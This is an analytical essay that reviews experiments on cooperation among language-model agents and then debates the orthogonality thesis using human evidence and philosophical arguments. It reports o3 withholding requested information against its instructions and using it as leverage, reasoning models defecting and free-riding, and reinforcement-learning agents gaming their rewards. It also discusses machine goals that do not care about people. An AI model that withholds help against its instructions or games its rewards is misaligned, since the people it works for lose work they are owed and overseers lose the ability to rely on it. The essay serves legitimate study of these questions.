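In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive. They put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds, and did this five times for each of eight models. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece was free and the sender kept it, but only the copy that submitted a task earned money for it. The instructions told every copy to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

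A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting every finished task. A model could fall short through a failure of will, by not sending what others asked for, or through a failure of competence, by not making the right requests or not submitting finished work. Yadav and colleagues separated these by automating one side of the exchange at a time. The figures are percentages of those 204 tasks.

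| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests will) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest example of a model that could cooperate but often didn't. It did nearly as well as the program when the others' answers came automatically, but when it had to answer requests itself, it sent truthful information only about 60 percent of the time. At that rate, four requests would all be answered only 13 percent of the time, so moderate withholding can stop most of the work. In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and called one piece "a great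 bargaining chip". The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no such language. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was poor at requesting information and finishing tasks.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker than Yadav and colleagues suggest. When the system made o3-mini's requests automatically, its output fell from 50 to 17 percent, which unwillingness to share doesn't explain. It also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it was able to finish, down from 95 percent, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. The many automatic requests may have confused it. Even o3 submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished in that condition, so some of its apparent unwillingness to cooperate was a lack of competence.

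The data don't establish any trend between capability and cooperation, although the title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. Across the eight models, output correlated at 0.16 with a general capability rating. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study does show that a capable model can fail to help when it has been instructed to and loses nothing by helping.

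### Earlier results

Two studies from 2025 found larger drops in cooperation among reasoning models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in single-round games, with 100 trials of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In the public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a fund, which doubled the points and split them equally. A contributor got back only 50 of their own 100 points, but the group earned the most if all four contributed.

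| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game (points given out of 100) | Prisoner's dilemma (cooperated) | Public goods game (contributed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

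The o1 model also punished less often than GPT-4o. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to penalize the taker in 98 percent of trials, and o1 did so in 59 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less in one game and more in two others.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-o1 groups contributed only about 20 percent of the time throughout. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

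In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. It could also choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and one whose members could not. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting played only one each.

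The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People had contributed 18.3 in the experiment that the researchers adapted. The least generous model, o1-mini, gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions.

### One model with more reasoning

Most of these comparisons are between different models, so reasoning isn't the only thing that changes. A few results come closer to showing what happens when one model reasons more.

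*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 25 models and 38 games in over 51,000 trials. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
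| GPT-4o | Public goods, played once | 96% | 33% (15 steps) | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, played once | 99% | 93% | Li and Shirado |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and its "thinking" version | Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
| o3-mini | Public goods, repeated | 9.3 of 20 tokens (low effort) | 11.1 (medium), 12.6 (high) | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |

With more reasoning, cooperation fell sharply in GPT-4o, barely changed in two other models, and rose in o3-mini, although o3-mini's high-effort figure comes from a single game in which contributions varied widely. If reasoning by itself made models selfish, cooperation should fall clearly in every row.

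Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma between 69 and 72 percent of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 nano. The OpenAI figures exaggerate the decline because GPT-5 nano is a very small model, and the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Still, as both developers' models became more capable, cooperation rose at Google and fell at OpenAI.

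### Comparison with human play

The reasoning models in de Melo and colleagues' study played much like the higher-scoring students at Warwick, who kept cooperating with cooperative partners and defected against partners who defected. In games played once, o1 cooperated little, much like the deliberate, selfish minority in Tokyo. Li and Shirado took their title from a human experiment in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time. Psychologists still dispute what that experiment shows, and it concerned time spent thinking, not intelligence.

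The differences between the students and the models are at least as important. In the small London experiment, the more and less intelligent players' cooperation rates differed by 16 percentage points, while those of Google's two models differed by 93 points in the prisoner's dilemma. The higher-scoring students learned to cooperate with experience of the repeated game, but groups of o1 never did. Li and Shirado had not told the models that the game would continue, though the models could see that the rounds kept coming.

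Models also enforce cooperation differently from people. In the human version of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every model gave more rewards than punishments. A developer's choices seem to matter more than how much a model reasons, and studies of human intelligence have no equivalent of a developer.

### Why reasoning might change how a model plays

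One explanation is that reasoning leads a model to calculate its own payoff and act on it, but this does not fit all the results. Models often give reasons consistent with it, as when o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. However, a selfish player in the dictator game would keep everything, and o1 gave away an average of 42 points out of 100. o3 also withheld information from its colleagues even though it gained nothing by doing so.

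Calculating one's own payoff can also lead to cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, ten times in each condition. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the researchers told the models how similar their partner was to them, six went from never cooperating at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent, mostly citing their own payoff. With de Melo and colleagues' payoffs, if the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *p* and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) points and defecting is worth 3. Cooperating is therefore better if *p* is above one third. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the model's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

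A second explanation is that models learned the standard answers from textbooks. Introductions to game theory teach that a selfish player should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and many recommend tit-for-tat, or copying the partner's last move, when the game is repeated. The reasoning models in de Melo and colleagues' study mentioned tit-for-tat by name, so they recognized the game despite the story about investment projects. A model that reasons at length is more likely to recognize a famous problem and recall the standard answer. But the textbook answers for a selfish player can't explain o1's gifts in the dictator game either.

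Models may also recognize that they are in an experiment. Li and Shirado began their instructions by telling the model that it was taking part in a study. This could make a model more cooperative, if it tries to make a good impression, or less cooperative, if it treats the game as an exam question with a correct answer. The model o3 still withheld information in the simulated company, which looked less like a laboratory game but was also plainly artificial.

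The wording and layout of prompts can have enormous effects. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether a game was presented as, for example, diplomacy or a meeting with a casual friend. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout, answering without reasoning, cooperated 100 percent of the time when the prompt showed no past rounds, 0.2 percent with one, 99.3 percent with three and 0 percent with five. In the simulated company, adding three explicit rules (request what you need, send what others request, submit finished tasks) doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

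Although wording can't explain why two models respond differently to the same prompt, it limits what we can conclude from a single cooperation rate. Gemini 3 models always defected in the last round of Affonso's games, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 61 percent of last rounds with generous partners in de Melo and colleagues' study.

More reasoning may have had such different effects on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because training teaches each model its own way of approaching such games, and reasoning lets it apply that approach more consistently. This explanation fits best, but it is only a hypothesis because no one outside the developers knows exactly how these models were trained.

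### Playing for points

The students at Warwick played for money they could spend. De Melo and colleagues told the models, as they had told people, that points would become tickets in a $30 lottery, but no model could win or spend anything. Points matter to a model only if it thinks its task is to earn them, and it had to guess the aim because Li and Shirado's prompts, like those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, didn't state it. We wouldn't conclude that people are greedy because they bankrupt their friends at Monopoly, since they are playing the game as they understand it.

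The same caution applies to models that cooperate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57 percent of the last rounds in Affonso's games, even though they had no self-interested reason to. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the final round. They could also have learned in post-training to play a cooperative character in games without gaining a lasting concern for the other player.

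The behaviour of o3 in the simulated company is more informative, because o3 acted against the aim stated in its instructions. But the prompt also showed how much each copy had earned, which might have suggested a competition. A final goal should keep influencing a model's choices when the points, wording and setting change. Llama 4 Scout went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating when its prompt showed one past round, which is hard to explain by a final goal of either kindness or greed.

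## What the human evidence says about the orthogonality thesis

The relevance of the human studies to the orthogonality thesis depends on the version of the thesis. The studies can't refute the possibility claim and give it only limited support. They provide some evidence about the practical claim, but it is weak.

### What could refute the possibility claim

A single highly intelligent agent with immoral or trivial goals would prove the possibility claim. Refuting it would require showing that no such agent is possible, and a correlation shows only what is usual. If the correlation between intelligence and moral conduct were 0.7, far higher than any in the human studies, about one in 600 people with an IQ of 145 would still behave worse than the average person.

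Even if every brilliant person in history had been kind, that would not refute the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence might make any mind kind, or these people might have been kind because they had human motives. Only a strict law covering every possible mind would refute the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* allows that such a law may exist, and points out that the law of gravity would also have seemed wildly improbable long before anyone discovered it. But researchers couldn't establish a law about all minds by studying only human ones.

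Cruel geniuses such as Shirō Ishii show that high intelligence can coexist with immorality, but only at human levels of ability. Morality might become unavoidable at some higher level that nobody has reached. Human history also has few examples of people with truly trivial final goals, such as making paperclips for their own sake.

Armstrong bases his main argument on agents that someone could design, at least in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, whatever the reward is for. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so he also argues that physically possible agents could have almost any goal.

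### The step from possibility to likelihood

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses the thesis's defenders of making a *motte-and-bailey* argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. The safe claim is that unfriendly AI is possible. A bolder claim is that it is fairly likely, and the boldest is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so an AI's goals will almost certainly be bad for us.

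The essay cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asked why, without a specific reason, anyone should expect developers to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals. One specific reason is that developers are aiming at the target, though they may miss. The essay adds other possible reasons, such as that a system might have to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. Both that suggestion and the assumption that real systems' goals will be close to random are speculative.

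It is fair to criticize someone who cites the orthogonality thesis as evidence that AI will be hostile, but not everyone who worries about AI does this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the modest claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The paper examines an argument for catastrophic risk that needs further premises, including that agents with most goals would have reasons to seek power.

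Similarly, optimists sometimes show that intelligence and morality are linked in people, which makes a link in machines conceivable, and then talk as if they had shown that such a link in machines was likely.

### How far human data should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that intelligence tends to produce moral goals in *any* mind. If there is such a general tendency, they would expect to find a positive correlation among humans with a probability of 0.8. If there isn't, they would still expect one with a probability of 0.6, because prudence, schooling or shared human motives could produce it. These numbers are only illustrative. After learning that the human correlation is positive, they should give the general tendency a probability of

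(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16/0.64 = 25 percent

The human data are evidence for the general tendency, because the correlation was somewhat more likely if the tendency exists. They raise the probability only from 20 to 25 percent, because the correlation was likely even without the tendency. Someone who thought the correlation equally likely in both cases should stay at 20 percent.

Ten human studies would make us surer that the correlation exists in people, but would leave the probability that it holds for minds in general at about 25 percent. Once we know that the correlation exists in humans, we expect the next human study to find it too, whether or not the tendency extends to other minds. If each of the ten studies counted as fresh evidence, the probability would rise to 82 percent.

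The calculation also favors the optimist by assuming a clear positive correlation, even though the human results vary a lot depending on how morality is measured.

A better test would look for a result that is hard to explain without a general tendency. Suppose researchers found that intelligence reliably improved the conduct of people with almost no concern for others. If that result had a probability of 0.6 with a general tendency and 0.2 without one, it would raise the probability of the tendency from 25 to 50 percent. The existing studies of psychopathy are too inconsistent to establish that intelligence has this effect.

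### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known argument from human experience against the practical claim in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks separating intelligence from good goals to that extent normally takes some effort. Since "orthogonal" means "at right angles", he calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

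The joke also works in statistics. Two sets of scores can be drawn as arrows in the usual way, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A correlation of 0 corresponds to a right angle, and a correlation of 0.2 to an angle of about 78 degrees. Aaronson doesn't say how large his angle is.

His main argument rests on education, which he believes has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. If learning had no effect on goals, he says, we couldn't regard education as a means of moral improvement, and it would be better to keep anyone with different values ignorant. He finds it hard to believe that a machine could master moral philosophy, even if only to deceive us, without ever using it to question its own goal.

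A reader, Joshua Zelinsky, replied that education might improve people because of how human brains typically work, in which case the effect would not be evidence about minds in general. This rebuts the argument as a claim about all minds, since education could improve humans without improving a paperclip maximizer. The Minnesota study also suggests that what students learn depends on the values around them.

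In the same discussion, Aaronson said that in his experience, kindness doesn't correlate with intelligence or education, but the ability to make justified moral decisions in unfamiliar situations does. Similarly, more capable language models have more moral knowledge but don't reliably behave better. To be safe, an AI needs to be kind as well as good at moral judgment.

### The Second World War as a test

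Aaronson also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He says that Nazis with doctorates were mostly second-rate and resented their better colleagues, and he names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. By contrast, he lists many brilliant people on the Allied side, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Lise Meitner. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people.

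The list is poor evidence that intelligence leads people to reject Nazism, because the Nazis drove out many of the people on it. An April 1933 law required the government to dismiss employees, including university staff, who had a Jewish grandparent or opposed the party. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) names Szilard, Bethe and Meitner among the displaced physicists. It also cites a study that found that the 15 percent of physicists dismissed from German universities accounted for 64 percent of German physics citations.

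On those figures, the average dismissed physicist had about ten times as many citations as the average physicist who stayed. Those who stayed would have looked second-rate by comparison even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's politics.

Educated people who were free to join the party would be a fairer comparison. *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023) describes a report in *The Lancet* finding that 50 to 65 percent of non-Jewish German doctors had joined by 1945, a much higher share than in any other academic profession. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, analysed the records of about 11 million party members and put membership at about one in six German adults. That would be only about one man in three even if every member had been a man.

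Bosshart and colleagues also found that members of the SS, the regime's elite paramilitary force, were better educated than ordinary party members and seemed more fanatical. The SS required educational qualifications for its higher ranks, which may partly explain the difference in education. Doctors may have joined for their careers, and education isn't the same as intelligence. These figures don't show that intelligent people were more likely to be Nazis, but they make it hard to believe that education gave people much protection against Nazism.

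The Nazis' supporters also included first-rate scientists. According to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein’s "Jewish Science"*, the Nobel laureates in physics Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark led the campaign for an "Aryan physics". Two more exceptions don't disprove a tendency, but they weaken Aaronson's suggestion that there were hardly any.

The outcome of the war is also hard to interpret. Another reader pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, for a government that purged its own intellectuals. Hans Hellmann, a pioneering quantum chemist, fled Germany for the Soviet Union and died there in the Great Purge. Germany did lose many talented scientists through persecution, and some of them later worked on the American atomic bomb. This shows that decent countries attract clever people, but it doesn't give Aaronson the evidence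 he needs that intelligence makes people decent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection, that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share many emotions and much of their culture. A different kind of mind could reflect on its goals and settle on something that has no place for us. Aaronson replied that he had no other evidence, and that his claim was only about the kinds of minds people are likely to design. He expects such systems to learn about the world and about what they ought to do at the same time. When someone asked why he was so confident, he said he wasn't, and that his analogies only lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will destroy the world. That is a reasonable use of weak evidence, though the war should lower the estimate very little.

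### Kant and the "morality explosion"

Some philosophers think that reason itself leads to good values. If they are right, the link should extend to machines. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) considers what this would mean for an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design even better ones. If Kant was right that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational, the intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion".

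Chalmers lists several ways the Kantian argument that greater intelligence brings greater morality could fail. Intelligence might not bring rationality. Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be extremely intelligent without having that kind. Intelligence might also affect values without making them more moral. Or Kant might be wrong that rationality leads to morality.

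Even if intelligence correlates positively with rationality, and rationality with morality, intelligence may not correlate positively with morality. If the first two correlations are both 0.5, the third could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the first two add up to more than 1, which requires each to be above about 0.71 if they are equal. Kant's view avoids this problem only because he thought the link between full rationality and morality was strict.

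Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that reason alone can't set anyone's goals, though he says he can't be certain. He points out that engineers can build at least limited systems in which goals are separate from reasoning. But it isn't obvious that every AI will work like this, or that people do.

A morality explosion might not benefit humans. Chalmers says developers would find it harder to control the values of later systems, since a more intelligent system might reject its predecessor's values as irrational. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) warns against assuming that the correct values would favour humans. A machine designed to be friendly might discover some higher purpose and conclude that humans don't matter.

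### Whether a machine would act on moral truths

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a modern version of the realist argument. It takes Parfit's example of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and applies it to machines. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goals.

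Bentham's Bulldog argues that a machine good only at achieving goals couldn't take over the world, because doing so requires understanding mathematics and logic. A machine that can discover such abstract truths should also be able to discover moral ones. Our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't show much. We can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who refuses to believe in evolution, but we wouldn't expect a machine with excellent general reasoning to be like that.

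One commenter compared moral assumptions to the axioms of geometry. For centuries Euclid's axioms seemed to be the only possible ones, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without one of them. An intelligent being might likewise start from different moral assumptions without contradicting itself. A moral realist will say that some starting points are mistaken, just as it is a mistake to think that one plus one is three.

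Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism an 85 percent chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50 percent. If the thesis is true whenever realism is false, these figures imply about a 59 percent chance that the rest of the argument against the thesis works when realism is true. The main doubt about the rest of the argument is whether knowing a moral truth would make a machine act on it.

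Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a superintelligence need not be moral. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, not skill at moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. Like Häggström, Dung thinks that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will nearly always lack a reason to change that goal. In a summary for general readers, he compares this to wanting your football team to win, which gives you no reason to start supporting the other side.

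People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, which seems to count against Dung. He replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which reasoning doesn't change. He also argues that humans and AI may differ, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they aren't in people. In that case, even if an optimist were correct about every human study, those conclusions could fail to apply to machines.

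Dung also considers an argument that combines moral realism with *internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, internalism seems to guarantee that it will be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

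He replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, but this verdict would not prevent the deaths.

A realist could respond that such a machine doesn't truly understand morality, and so isn't superintelligent in every respect. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's answer to this kind of objection, that an agent could excel at planning and choosing means without having whatever else it needs to grasp moral truths fully. The realist may be right that such a machine shouldn't be called "superintelligent", but it would still be dangerous.

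Dung's argument, like Häggström's, is strongest for a machine with one clear final goal. Aaronson suspects that real systems will have several vague, changeable goals, one of which might be to act wisely. Such a machine would have a reason to revise its other goals as it learned more about morality. But the aim of acting wisely would have to come from its developers or from human text, so its good conduct would not come from intelligence alone.

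Current training methods give Dung's argument some support. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward and the system learns to get more of it. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended, so greater skill didn't make their behaviour more sensible. Dung leaves open whether a developer could train a system to do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks no matter which reward they chose, and whether the argument extends to systems trained in other ways.

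### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues against the thesis without relying on moral truths. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but it denies that machines will keep trivial goals as they compete and improve themselves. It predicts that systems that value intelligence for its own sake should outcompete systems that want paperclips, so machines will tend to make greater intelligence their main goal.

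A trivial goal takes continual work to keep. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep working out what still counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. Suppose two populations of AI systems start out equal and double every generation, except that one loses 1 percent each time because of this extra work. After 500 generations, that population will make up less than 1 percent of the total.

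The usual answer is that a clever paperclip maximizer would pursue intelligence and resources first, as a means to making paperclips later, and so would have almost no disadvantage. The essay grants that this is possible, but argues that the machine's original goal probably would not survive so much reflection and change.

Human beings are the main example in the argument that machines will come to value intelligence above all. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, study abstract mathematics and build particle colliders. On this account, curiosity about the next valley grew into the urge to map the universe. The example is a fair reason to doubt that a machine will keep exactly the goal its training rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that machines will value intelligence above all, since most people don't.

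Competition might also end early if one system gained control before its rivals caught up. That system could then keep its trivial goal because no rival would be left to outcompete it. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that the system would need to keep getting smarter to stay in control. But the system could get smarter as a means to its original goal. A commenter added that ants are extremely successful without being very intelligent, and that small programs able to copy themselves with few resources might beat a few brilliant ones.

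Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little reason for optimism. It would refute the idea that every goal is equally likely to last, but it supports the practical claim that an intelligent machine might not care about people. A machine that cared only about becoming more intelligent would have no more concern for them than a paperclip maximizer. The argument should also worry developers who plan to train machines to be kind, because if reflection and competition can wear away a desire for paperclips, they might do the same to kindness.
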